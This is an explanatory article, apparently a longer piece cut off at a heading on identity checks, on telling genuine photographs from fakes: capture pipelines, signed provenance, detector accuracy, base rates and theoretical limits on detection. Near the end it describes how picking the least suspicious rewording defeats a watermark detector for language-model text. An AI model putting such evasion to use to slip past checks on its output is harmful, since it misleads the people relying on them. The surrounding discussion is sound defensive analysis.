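# Telling genuine recordings from fakes when an adversary controls the input

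## What "genuine" means, and who can change a recording on its way to the viewer

Media authentication means establishing whether a photograph, video, sound recording or sensor reading is what someone presents it as. Courts, insurers and newsrooms have always had to do this, and for most of the history of photography they could rely on convincing forgeries taking skill and time to make. Generative AI has removed much of the need for both. *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026) describes a resulting asymmetry in which attackers can easily produce plausible false media in bulk, while defenders must either prove that an item is genuine or detect manipulation under uncertainty.

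Defenders have two main kinds of technical check. Artifact-based detection inspects the finished file for traces left by generation or editing. In signed capture, the recording device attaches a digital signature (a piece of data computed with a secret key) when it records, and anyone can later test the file against that signature. The two checks fail for different reasons, and neither establishes whether what the recording shows actually happened, which is usually what people want to know.

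### From a damaged roof to an insurer's screen

Suppose that after a storm, a homeowner photographs a hole in her roof with her phone and sends the picture to her insurer. The input pipeline is everything the picture passes through before the claims adjuster judges it, and somebody could interfere at any point along it.

The scene itself is the earliest of these points, and the homeowner could mislead the viewer there even if her phone works perfectly. She could widen the hole before taking the picture, photograph a neighbour's roof, or point the phone at a screen showing some other roof, which is called recapture.

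A phone's camera sensor turns light into a grid of numbers. Someone with access to the inside of the phone could replace those numbers as they leave the sensor. This is an example of stream injection, which means replacing the sensor's data before it reaches the software that judges it. Injection can also happen later, in the firmware, the low-level software that runs the camera hardware. Firmware normally reconstructs colour from the raw numbers, suppresses noise and often merges several exposures into one. These legitimate steps already alter the recording considerably, and modified firmware could make illegitimate changes at the same stage.

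The operating system then passes the image to an application, usually with the date and location. Whoever controls the operating system can give the application an old image as if it were live, or a false date. That control is much harder to gain on some devices than on others. Phones protect their software from their owners much better than most other devices do. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), notes that the owner administers most devices other than phones, and that most operating systems let an administrator replace or modify any program on the machine.

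Next, the application crops, compresses and saves the recording. It may also retouch it. Young and colleagues note that some photo applications apply AI touch-ups without the user realizing it, so an honest homeowner could send her insurer an AI-altered photograph.

The application saves a file containing pixels and metadata, which is data about the picture, such as when and with what settings the camera took it. Ordinary EXIF metadata carries no signature, so anyone can rewrite the date as easily as they can retouch the pixels. A platform then delivers the file. Social media and messaging services often resize and recompress uploads, and Erokhin and Komendantova point out that these routine operations can erase the faint signals that forensic tools depend on. Some sites also strip the metadata, so evidence can be lost without anyone intending harm.

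The viewer's own software is the last step. It displays the picture and perhaps a verdict on whether it is genuine, and someone who controls the software can change either. A false caption can mislead the viewer with even less effort, because it requires no change to the file.

Almost no photograph anyone looks at is therefore "unaltered" in a strict sense. It matters which changes happened, and after what point. A signature made at one point in the pipeline can expose later changes but not earlier ones. If the application signs the picture, the signature can expose changes the platform makes, but it doesn't make the operating system, the firmware, the sensor or the roof any more trustworthy.

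### Four claims in one word

When the homeowner calls her photograph genuine, she is making several claims at once, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for the rest.

Integrity means only that the file has not changed since someone signed it. A forger can sign a forgery, and the signature will be intact. Young and colleagues make the same point about the statements that accompany a signed file, which may be false from the start or may come from someone re-signing the file later.

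The claim of origin is that the image came from a particular sensor, which is different from knowing who signed the file. If a news agency receives a picture by email and signs it before publication, readers can tell that the agency stands behind the picture, but not which camera took it or whether it came from a camera at all.

The claim of time is that the sensor captured the image when the homeowner says it did. An independent time-stamping service can help establish the latest possible capture time, but not the earliest. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which publishes an open standard for signed provenance data, explains that a trusted time-stamp establishes that this exact file existed at a given moment (C2PA, 2025). If the stamp reads Tuesday at 14:00, the capture took place no later than that, but it could have taken place ten years before. To rule out an earlier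 capture, we need something in the recording that nobody could have known earlier, like the day's newspaper in a hostage photograph, and relying on that again means trusting the scene and the pixels. The phone's clock does give a capture time directly, but that time is only as reliable as the clock.

The claim about the event is that the picture shows something real, in this case that this storm made this hole in this roof. The insurer's payment depends on this claim.

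Any of these claims can be true without the others. For example, a picture that reaches a newsroom through three messaging services, with no metadata left, may show a real massacre. A picture of a computer screen may be unaltered, with its origin and time correctly recorded, even though the event on the screen never happened.

Provenance is the recorded origin and editing history of a file. Authenticity, in the ordinary sense, is whether a recording truthfully shows what someone says it shows. The field's terminology makes the two easy to confuse. The C2PA technical specification defines authenticity as a set of facts, such as the provenance data, "that can be cryptographically verified as not having been tampered with". By that definition, a signed photograph of a faked hole is authentic. The definition is harmless inside the specification, where every reader can look it up, but an adjuster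 who sees the word on a screen will take it in the ordinary sense.

The people who build these systems are mostly careful about the distinction. C2PA says it does not judge whether provenance data is "true", only whether the data is well-formed, free from tampering and signed by a party on a known trust list. Young and colleagues write that validated provenance "is not proof that the content is true", and that trust in the content has to come from trust in the signer. Even when marketing its Reference Image feature for signed sensor data, Apple (2026) promises only to confirm "what the sensor saw at the moment of capture" and makes no promise about the roof itself.

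### Four adversaries

An adversary's skill matters less, for choosing a check, than which part of the pipeline the adversary controls.

An adversary who controls only the file after publication can edit it, recompress it or strip its provenance data. If the cryptography is sound, this adversary cannot change a signed file and keep the original signature valid. Removing the signature is easier, and a screenshot is often enough, so a missing signature is weak evidence of anything. Erokhin and Komendantova cite official guidance that the absence of provenance data does not prove manipulation, which follows as long as most cameras do not sign their recordings.

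An adversary who controls the recording device is much more dangerous to signed capture, because they can falsify the data before the device signs it, and the signature will still check out. This adversary may be the device's owner or someone who has broken into it.

An adversary who controls the scene needs no technical ability. The device, its keys and its software all work as intended, and the device faithfully records a staged event.

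The remaining adversary controls the tool that reports the verdict, and doesn't need to touch the scene, the device or the file. Young and colleagues warn that someone who controls the local machine can intercept the result of a properly working validator (the software that checks a signature and reports the outcome) and change it before anybody reads it. They worry less about giving applications open access to a validator on a personal device, since users who abused it would only "be attacking themselves". That is right when the person running the check is the one relying on it, but not when the homeowner shows the adjuster a green tick on her own phone.

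One person may hold several of these positions. The homeowner controls the scene, the phone and the file, while the insurer controls the tool that gives the verdict. A stranger who alters a news agency's photograph and reposts it controls only the file, and signed capture works far better against the stranger than against the homeowner. Some adversaries, perhaps including a dishonest insurer, want an authentic recording to look synthetic. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks in either direction, whether they make a fake look real or a real recording look fake.

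### The building blocks of signed capture

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file of any size. SHA-256, a widely used formula, always produces 256 bits. Changing one pixel of a photograph changes the output completely, and nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same output. If the homeowner reads her photograph's hash over the telephone and the adjuster's computer gets the same string from the file it received, they have the same file. Soft hashes stay the same under small edits, so they help find copies but can't prove that nothing changed. A hash alone will not stop a forger, who can alter the picture and compute a new hash.

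A pair of keys solves that problem. The private key is a secret number, and the public key is a number derived from it. The owner can give the public key to everyone because working backwards from it to the private key is not feasible. A newspaper could print its public key on the front page and keep the private key in a safe. Every reader could then check signatures that only the newspaper could make.

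To sign a file *m*, the signer computes its hash *H*(*m*) and uses a private key *k* to produce the digital signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *H*(*m*)). Anyone who has the file, the signature and the public key *K* can run Verify(*K*, *H*(*m*), *s*), which succeeds only if the holder of the matching private key signed that exact hash. If the newspaper signs a photograph and somebody brightens the sky in a copy, the copy has a different hash and the check fails.

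The reader still has to find out whose key *K* is. A certificate is a signed statement, from an organization called a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given party. When a web browser connects to a bank, it checks that the bank's certificate was signed by an authority on a list it already holds, either directly or through a chain of intermediate certificates. C2PA uses the same certificate format as browsers, with a separate list of accepted authorities. The reliability of a certificate depends on how well the authority checked whoever requested it.

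The remaining parts protect the device that does the signing. With secure boot, a device checks each piece of its system software before running it. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes how this works on an iPhone. When the phone starts, its processor runs code that Apple fixed in read-only memory when the chip was made. That code contains an Apple public key, and startup continues only if the next component has a valid Apple signature. Each component then checks the next in the same way, up to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Nothing checks the read-only code itself, so everyone has to trust it. Secure boot also doesn't protect against mistakes in software that Apple signed.

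A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that holds keys and runs code apart from the main operating system. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* explains that software on the iPhone can use the enclave's hardware keys for encryption but cannot extract them, and that the enclave is designed to keep sensitive data safe even if an attacker compromises the main kernel. However, an attacker who cannot extract a signing key may still be able to get false data signed with it. Young and colleagues find that most platforms have hardware that stops a signing key from leaving the device, but very limited protection against an unauthorized application using the key on the device.

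Attestation addresses part of that gap. It is a signed statement by hardware about which device it is and what software it is running. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the internet engineering community's reference description, and it gives the example of a bank whose systems refuse to transact with any machine not known to be in a good state. The machine, or "attester", produces evidence about itself. A "verifier" compares the evidence with reference values for software it considers acceptable, and the bank, the "relying party", decides what to do with the result. Each stage of startup normally measures the next before running it. The read-only startup code measures the bootloader, typically by taking its hash, and the bootloader measures the kernel, so tampered software cannot rewrite the record of its own measurement. Unlike secure boot, which blocks unapproved software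 on the device itself, attestation lets a distant party find out what is running and decide how to respond. Android and iOS both offer attestation services that can report cryptographically whether the expected signing application is running unmodified.

### Which check bears on which claim

Together, these parts let a device bind an image to a key, the key to a known kind of device, and the device to known software. Artifact-based detection instead draws statistical conclusions from the pixels or sound. It needs no cooperation from the camera, which is an advantage because most recordings have no signature to check. But relying on the pixels or sound alone also limits it. Erokhin and Komendantova argue that authenticity is not purely something one can infer from pixels or waveforms, and often depends on the process that produced them. The table compares the two checks on each claim, assuming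 both work as intended.

| Claim | Inspecting the finished file | Signed capture |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity: the file has not changed since signing | Indirect. Inspection may reveal some edits, but cannot tell whether they came before or after signing. | Direct. Any change to the signed data makes the check fail. |
| Origin: the image came from a particular sensor | Statistical. Patterns in the image may fit a camera or count against it. | Strong, if the key stays in the device and the device signs only what its own sensor delivers. |
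| Time: the sensor captured the image when stated | Slight. Shadows or weather may contradict a date, and unsigned metadata is easy to edit. | Partial. A trusted time-stamp sets a latest possible time; the capture time itself depends on the device's clock. |
| Event: the image shows something that happened | Indirect. Traces of generation count against the claim, but a lack of traces does not establish it. | None directly. The signature covers what the sensor recorded, whatever stood in front of it. |

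## Inspecting the finished file for traces of forgery

An adjuster who has only the homeowner's file can still examine it. Cameras, image generators and editing programs produce pixels differently, so each tends to leave statistical patterns that the others do not. Examiners sometimes look for these patterns by eye, but more often software computes a score from the file and flags it if the score crosses a threshold that someone has chosen.

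Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of fakes that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate is very informative alone. To compare detectors without settling on a threshold, researchers use the AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. Balanced accuracy averages a detector's accuracy on fakes and its accuracy on genuine items, and guessing scores 50%.

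### Sensor noise

Most traces can only count against a file. Sensor noise can count in its favour, because it can tie a picture to one particular camera. Small manufacturing flaws make each pixel on a sensor read slightly too bright or too dark, by the same proportion in every photograph. Examiners call this pattern photo-response non-uniformity, or PRNU. If *X* is the light that reaches the sensor, the recorded image is roughly

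*Y* = (1 + *K*) *X* + *Θ*

where *K* is the camera's fixed pattern and *Θ* is all the other noise. To estimate *K*, an examiner collects a few dozen pictures from the camera, runs a noise-removing filter on each, and keeps what the filter took out. Combining these leftovers cancels most of the random noise and leaves the fixed pattern. The examiner then extracts the noise from the disputed picture and measures how well it correlates with the pattern when the two line up, compared with how well it correlates when they are shifted apart. A high ratio indicates a match.

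Matching a photograph to a camera by its sensor's fixed pattern used to work very well. Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Martín-Del-Río (2025), in *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images*, cite an older validation on more than a million images from 6,896 cameras. The usual threshold, a ratio of 60, found 97.6% of true matches and gave one false match in 100,000 comparisons. But the method relies on the sensor being the only source of a fixed pattern. On a modern phone, the image-processing software leaves one too, and phones of the same model run the same software. When Vázquez-Padín and colleagues compared photographs from the international versions of the Galaxy S9 and S10 with the pattern of a single S10, most scored above 60, including those from other phones. On the cheaper Galaxy A53 to A56, most scores exceeded 10,000 whether or not the phone being tested had taken the picture.

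In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) tested the hardest version of the task on 30 recent phones, comparing each picture only with phones of the same model and software version. They set the threshold to allow 5% false matches, which they consider too many for forensic work. Even so, the standard test found only 11.2% of true matches on iPhone 17 Pro Max phones running one version of iOS, and about half on Google's Pixel 10 phones. Each phone's own sensor pattern was still present beneath the pattern its group shared. Subtracting from each score the average that the same picture got against the other phones in its group raised the rate on those iPhones to 93.8%. Loison and colleagues don't think the method is ready for casework, because they had at most six phones in any group and the method assumes that the right phone is among the candidates.

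If the homeowner lets the adjuster take reference pictures with her phone, a match may support her claim that the image came from it, though with much less certainty than the older figures suggest. A match wouldn't support her claim about the roof, because a photo of a screen or print also carries the phone's noise. Detecting such recaptured pictures requires other, specialized detectors.

### Compression, frequency and decoder traces

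JPEG compression splits a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. The rounding leaves regular gaps in the distribution of those amounts. If someone pastes part of one photograph into another, the pasted area often carries rounding from a different grid or quality setting, and an examiner can map the mismatch. When a messaging service recompresses the whole picture, the new rounding weakens the earlier traces.

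Many image generators enlarge a small internal image to full size, which can also leave frequency traces, such as periodic peaks in the spectrum or a faint checkerboard pattern. Early detectors looked for these traces, according to *NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026), the report of a detection contest.

A newer approach tests a picture with the generator's own autoencoder, a network that compresses images and restores them. Latent diffusion models, a common type of generator, compose a picture in compressed form and then use the autoencoder's second half, the decoder, to convert it into pixels. A picture that came from the decoder changes very little when it goes through the same autoencoder again. A real photograph changes more, because it was not limited to what that decoder can produce. In *Déjà VAE*, Pandey (2026)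 measured how specific this trace is to a particular decoder. With a false-positive rate of 5% and the generator's exact decoder, the test caught 94–100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator. With near-identical versions of the same decoders, it caught 7–42%.

That is excellent evidence when an examiner can guess which generator a forger used and can download its decoder. It is much less useful against a commercial generator whose decoder the company keeps private. Pandey tried eight autoencoders on a set of images collected from the web, and none recovered the signal. The trace is also fragile. Resizing an image once and then saving it as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, reduced recall by 19–27 percentage points in detectors that Pandey trained to read the trace.

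Small choices in building such a detector can matter as much as compression. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tests a similar reconstruction method on 1,500 images. Heavy JPEG compression lowered the AUC from 0.825 to 0.776 when one network measured how much each image had changed, but raised it from 0.740 to 0.762 when another network did. A buyer of a finished tool is unlikely to know which case applies.

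### Lighting, anatomy and lip movements

One physical check uses the shadows in the scene. In a sunlit photograph, straight lines drawn from points on shadows through the points on the objects that cast them should all meet at the sun's position in the image plane. An examiner can draw these lines for the homeowner's chimney and gutter and for the broken edge of the hole. If the lines from the hole lead somewhere else, somebody probably added the hole to the photograph. Compression hardly affects this test, and an adjuster can explain it to a court using a ruler.

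Passing such a test proves little. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave general-purpose AI models a fake picture of the Hollywood sign during a wildfire. GPT-5.6-sol classified it as real, with the explanation that the lighting and terrain were consistent with a real fire. Kimi-K3 classified it as fake, partly because of irregular letters and flames, but also because of outside knowledge that the sign had survived the fire.

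Human analysts rely on outside knowledge too. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team of seven labelled suspicious media from social networks. They checked whether lips matched speech, and looked for impossible anatomy and culturally implausible scenes. They also ran reverse image searches, looked for the original footage and read fact-checkers' articles. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained analysts can reach at least 90% accuracy, but they infer this from labellers disagreeing on fewer than 10% of items. Labellers can agree and still be wrong, and the team had left out every item it could not decide. Still, the estimate suggests how well people can do when they can use evidence from outside the file.

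### Trained classifiers and what they learn

Developers build most current detectors by showing a neural network many thousands of images labelled real or fake and adjusting it until its scores separate the two groups. They don't specify in advance which traces it should use. The network can therefore use differences too subtle for anyone to describe, but also differences that have nothing to do with forgery. Pandey found that in Chameleon, a widely used test set of web images, every real picture is exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated pictures is. A program that measured only width would get a nearly perfect score.

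The results therefore depend heavily on the design of the test. They depend most on whether the detector's developers had examples from the generator that made the fakes, and on whether the files had been resized and recompressed, as happens in ordinary sharing.

Young and colleagues estimate that proprietary detectors are around 95% accurate when the generator is known and there is no adversary. They call this speculation based on Microsoft's analyses to date, but the NTIRE contest supports it. The organizers assembled 108,750 real images and 185,750 images from 42 generators, and based each fake's prompt on a real photograph so that detectors could not rely on differences in subject matter. The training set covered 20 open-source generators, and the organizers reserved most of the best open models and all the commercial ones for later stages. Twenty teams submitted valid final solutions.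 The winner reached an AUC of 0.997 on clean images and 0.972 on images that the organizers had put through up to five distortions in sequence. Another team scored 0.995 on clean images but 0.834 on distorted ones.

The winning result doesn't fully test performance on unseen generators, because teams could add their own training data. The winners bought images from commercial services, including some from generators related to those the organizers had held back. A well-funded defender can do the same, but only once a new generator is available.

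Detectors score lower where developers have not had that chance. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports accuracy for each of 33 generators. B-Free, a well-regarded open detector from 2025, scored 98.9% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but 72.1% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 60.2% on the earlier GPT-Image-1.5. FOX, which scored highest on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 99.7%, scored 76.3% on GPT-Image-2. Video detectors show a similar gap. *DF26* (2026) reports that two of them did substantially worse on commercial generators than on open-source ones, and that one stayed close to chance in every type of scene tested.

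Recompression does further damage. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on clean and processed copies of the same images. One detector trained on its data fell from an AUC of 0.973 to 0.779 after processing. On the hardest processed images, which included the output of commercial generators, the best conventional detector trained elsewhere reached 0.550 and the best one trained on *REALIS* reached 0.752. These figures are well below the contest winner's 0.972, probably partly because the contest teams trained enormous models on every distortion they could think of, whereas *REALIS* deliberately kept several kinds of processing out of training.

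The studies also differ on the kind of error that processing causes. In *REALIS*, the loss came largely from false alarms on real images. *HEDGE* (2026) found the opposite with images that had passed through several platforms and edits. Most detectors still accepted over 90% of real images but caught almost no fakes, although the paper's own combination of detectors kept a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. An adjuster who knows that a picture came through a messaging service therefore can't tell whether to discount an alarm or an all-clear without knowing which error that detector tends to make.

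### Fakes that people actually circulated

Laboratory fakes may not resemble the fakes that circulate in practice. Chandra and colleagues gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as suspicious in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Nine open-source detectors had AUCs of 0.87 to 1.00 on the data in their original publications, but only 0.43 to 0.63 on this material. The best commercial products were 78% accurate on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio figure is probably too high, since the team had sometimes used commercial detectors to help decide which recordings were fake. Background music, which forgers often add, lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by about 18%.

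Better training closed much of the gap between free and paid tools. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that reworking a simple open detector raised its score on the same images from 63% to 81%.

The test by Yu and colleagues is more recent and harder. They followed news events and fact-checks to find 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated publicly, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Ten conventional detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. One of them, which Yu's team had trained, had a balanced accuracy of 95% across eight earlier test sets and 61% on this one. Every detector's AUC fell too, so the choice of threshold does not explain the drop.

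General-purpose AI models did better. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, caught 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of photographs. Some of that advantage came from reading the post around the picture. On twelve posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation, such as a watermark, and the text of the claim, the general-purpose models' average recall fell by 45 percentage points. They may also have been trained on some of these famous fakes. Neither advantage would help with a private photograph of a roof that had never been in the news.

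The detectors did worst on small edits, which are the ones an insurer should worry about. Yu and colleagues had the originals of 20 edited images. On 17 of these pairs, most detectors accepted both versions. In one pair, somebody had erased two parked vehicles from a photograph and submitted the result as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors accepted the original and rejected the edit.

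### What an alarm means when most files are genuine

Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are fake, and checks them with a detector that has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 95 of the fakes and 495 of the 9,900 genuine photographs. Only 95 of the 590 flagged photographs, or 16%, are fake. If the insurer rejected every flagged claim, it would turn away about five honest customers for each fraud it stopped.

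In general, if a fraction *p* of the files are fake, *t* is the true-positive rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are right, called precision, is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Precision depends on *p*, the share of photographs that are fake, which is determined by the insurer's customers and not by the detector. If half of the photographs were fake, the same detector's alarms would be right 95% of the time. If one in a hundred were fake, the false-positive rate would have to be below 1% for an alarm to be more likely right than wrong. The table applies the same arithmetic to rates that Yu and colleagues measured.

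| Detector | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Fakes flagged (of 100) | Genuine items flagged (of 9,900) | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 60 | 155 | 28% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 36 | 310 | 10% |
| Average of ten conventional detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 28 | 1,148 | 2% |
| FakeVLM, a specialist AI model | 66.5% | 49.5% | 67 | 4,903 | 1% |

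Gemini is more likely than the imaginary detector to be right when it flags a photograph as fake, even though it misses far more fakes. Fakes are so rare in the pile that the reliability of a flag depends mostly on the false-positive rate. Gemini's rate is based on ten mistakes in 638 photographs, so the true rate could easily be half as large or nearly twice as large.

Accuracy doesn't show any of this. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 commercial, open-source and general-purpose models on 100 difficult images, 79 of them fake. A program that always answered "fake" would score 79% accuracy on those images, and one that always answered "genuine" would score 99% on the insurer's pile. The study also found that some models ranked images well but classified them poorly at the threshold their makers had set, so an insurer should choose its own threshold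 using photographs like those its customers send.

The same caution applies to another figure from Young and colleagues, who cite the paper that introduced Chameleon for the claim that off-the-shelf detectors have a precision below 70% on challenging test sets. Fakes are usually far more common in such sets than in an insurer's inbox, where the same detectors' precision would be much lower. The flaw in image widths probably doesn't explain the low scores, since detectors trained elsewhere had not learned to use it, but it could inflate the scores of any detector later trained on Chameleon.

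### The case for using detectors anyway

Detection needs no cooperation from whoever made the file, unlike signatures or the watermarks that some companies embed in their generators' output. Deshmukh and colleagues call detectors "the only recourse" for the huge quantity of unmarked material already in circulation. Young and colleagues mostly recommend signed provenance, but they also see detectors as a last resort when other safeguards have failed, and as the main defence against forgers who run open-source or custom models.

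A weak alarm can also be useful to someone with time to follow it up. In the worked example, the insurer's staff would examine 590 photographs instead of 10,000, and those 590 would include 95 of the 100 frauds. A trained examiner can investigate why the alarm went off, request the original file or more pictures, and run a second tool that fails on different images. Yu and colleagues found 94 fakes that all ten conventional detectors missed, and Gemini caught 45 of them. B-Free, in turn, caught 79 fakes that Gemini missed. Flagging every image that either tool flags adds false alarms, which is one reason to have a person weigh the results.

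Developers can also make detectors harder to fool. In experiments by Young and colleagues, attackers who could not see inside a detector initially succeeded in 41% of attempts. After the team trained the detector on the attackers' images, the success rate fell to 2%. The researchers expect this training to stop less sophisticated attackers, and they cite other work in which strong attacks reduced the share of deepfakes caught to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. They also advise giving access only to trusted partners, limiting the number of queries, and returning a verdict without a confidence score, since scores help an attacker work out how the detector behaves. Withholding scores also denies honest examiners that information.

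The better a detector performs, the more people trust it, and so the more harm its remaining errors do, especially when it passes a fake. Young and colleagues call this a paradox. An adjuster whose tool is wrong a third of the time will keep inspecting roofs. But suppose the tool checks 10,000 photographs, catches 99 of the 100 fakes, and wrongly flags only 1% of the genuine ones. It then passes 9,802 photographs, of which one is fake. No sensible adjuster will go on checking them by hand, and the remaining fake has the approval of a trusted tool. Further training can make such cases rarer but can't rule them out, and there is a mathematical limit on what any detector can achieve as fakes become statistically closer to real recordings.

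## Why a clean result says little when the adversary chooses the input

Suppose the insurer's detector finds nothing wrong with the homeowner's photograph. How much that should reassure the adjuster depends on who chose the photograph, and here the homeowner did.

A detector works only from the file, so it gives the same pixels the same score whether a camera or a generator produced them. A dishonest customer can make a dozen forgeries and send only the best. The fakes that reach the insurer may therefore be better than the generator's average output, which makes a detector's accuracy on a benchmark a poor guide to how well it will catch them. As generators improve and forgers choose more carefully, their files come to resemble the real recordings that honest customers send. The score then depends less on whether the sender is honest, and wouldn't depend on it at all if the resemblance were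 perfect.

### A ceiling on every detector

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this argument into a theorem. They were writing about text, but the theorem holds for any two sources of data, including photographs. It relies on a quantity called the total variation distance. Let *G*(*E*) be the probability that a genuine file belongs to some set of files *E*, such as all photographs with a checkerboard pattern in their spectrum. Let *A*(*E*) be the probability that a file from the adversary belongs to it. The distance *d* is the largest gap between these probabilities that any choice of *E* can produce:

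*d* = max |*A*(*E*) − *G*(*E*)|

For digital files, this distance equals half the sum of |*A*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| over every possible file *x*. It is 1 when the two sources can't produce any of the same files, and 0 when both sources produce every file with the same probability.

The proof of the ceiling is short. Once someone has set its threshold, a detector divides all possible files into those it flags and those it passes. Take the flagged files as the set *E*. Then *A*(*E*) is the true-positive rate *t* and *G*(*E*) is the false-positive rate *f*, so

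*t* − *f* ≤ *d*

At a distance of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 5%, no detector can catch more than 15% of the fakes, regardless of its design or how much data its developers had. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, trace this limit to an older result in statistics, Le Cam's lemma. They also point out that a detector can make the gap between its detection rate and its false-positive rate equal to the distance by flagging every file that is more likely to have come from the adversary. That would require knowing how probable each file is among genuine files and among fakes, which nobody knows for photographs.

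The table applies the ceiling to the insurer's 10,000 photographs, 100 of them fake, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Averaging the ceiling over all false-positive rates gives the highest possible AUC, 1 − (1 − *d*)²/2.

| Distance *d* | Most fakes a detector can catch | Highest possible AUC | Fakes that still pass (of 100) | Share of passed photographs that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95% | 0.995 | 5 | 0.05% |
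| 0.5 | 55% | 0.875 | 45 | 0.48% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 0.680 | 75 | 0.79% |
| 0.1 | 15% | 0.595 | 85 | 0.90% |
| 0 | 5% | 0.500 | 95 | 1.00% |

In the top row, a clean result lowers the chance that a photograph is fake from 1% to about 0.05%. At a distance of 0.1, it lowers the chance only from 1% to 0.9%. At a distance of zero, the detector flags fakes and genuine photographs at the same rate, so a clean result doesn't change the chance that a photograph is fake.

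The ceiling limits detection even when the two sources still differ substantially. Sadasivan and colleagues suggest that a plagiarism checker should catch at least 90% of machine-written essays while accusing at most 1% of honest students. Meeting both targets requires a distance of at least 0.89 between the two sources.

A forger who can run the insurer's detector at home does even better. If dishonest customers submit only files that pass, all 100 fakes get through, while the detector still rejects 5% of the honest customers' photographs. Fakes then make up 1.05% of the photographs that pass, so a clean result is now very slight evidence that a photograph is fake. Sadasivan and colleagues measured the effect of such selection on text with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a language model puts into its output. When the attacker chose from several rewordings of each passage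 and kept the one with the least suspicious score, a detector with a false-positive rate of 1% caught fewer than 10% of the passages, and the text became only slightly worse.

None of this shows how small the distance is for today's fake photographs. A detector that performs well proves that the distance is large, but low scores on recent generators don't prove that detectors are near the ceiling, because the detectors may just be bad. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that more advanced models come closer to human writing. They estimated the distance for four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the larger versions did come closer. There are far too many possible passages to count, so they had to sort the model's vocabulary into five groups and compare sequences of groups. The same estimate would be even harder for a photograph, which contains millions of numbers.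 If a messaging service recompresses every file in the same way, the distance can shrink but can't grow, because the processing adds no information about who sent the file.

### When more samples help

Chakraborty and colleagues accept the theorem but think people have drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from it. The theorem concerns a single sample, and checkers often have many. Someone who suspects that a machine runs a Twitter account can read thousands of its posts and combine the weak evidence from each.

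If one coin lands heads 45% of the time and another 55%, the distance *d* between them is 0.1, and someone who sees a single toss can tell which coin it came from with 55% accuracy. After 100 tosses the accuracy is about 84%, and after 500 it is almost 99%. Chakraborty and colleagues show that the same happens with any two sources that differ at all. The distance between a collection of *n* independent samples from one source and a collection of *n* from the other approaches 1 exponentially fast as *n* grows. In their analysis, the number of samples needed for a given AUC grows with 1/*d*², so halving the distance requires about four times as many samples.

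Their experiments used news articles, Wikipedia paragraphs and machine-written counterparts, and the results fit the theory. Giving a simple classifier two passages from the same source instead of one raised its AUC from 0.73 to 0.97. Rewording the machine-written text lowered detection by roughly 15%, but longer passages remained easier to detect than short ones.

The reply works much less well for the insurer. At a distance of 0.1, an adjuster might need hundreds of photographs, but the homeowner sends five. The five also aren't independent, since they all show the same roof and perhaps the same forged hole. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that the stronger the dependence, the more samples are needed.

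A larger problem is that the homeowner chooses what goes into the collection. Suppose she sends 99 real photographs of her house, as an honest customer might, and one forged photograph of the hole. If the pictures are independent, the distance between her collection and an honest one is no greater than the distance for the single forgery, so the other 99 don't help expose it. They could still serve as references for a sensor-noise match, but only because pictures from one camera share a noise pattern and so are not independent. Chakraborty and colleagues have shown how to detect whether a machine is behind an account, which is a different problem from finding one fake among genuine pictures.

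If every item in a large collection is fake, the forger's selection makes detection harder but not impossible. Detection then depends on the statistical difference between genuine files and the fakes the forger chose to keep, and a large enough collection will reveal any difference. Selection can even expose the forger. A detector with a 5% false-positive rate should flag about five in every 100 genuine photographs. The chance that it flags none of the 100 is 0.6%, so a collection of that size with no flags deserves a second look.

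### Replacing the camera in an identity check

Banks and public agencies that enrol people online face the insurer's problem during a live check. An applicant photographs an identity document and then looks into the camera of a phone or laptop, which the applicant controls throughout. Software compares the face with the document and judges whether a live person is present.

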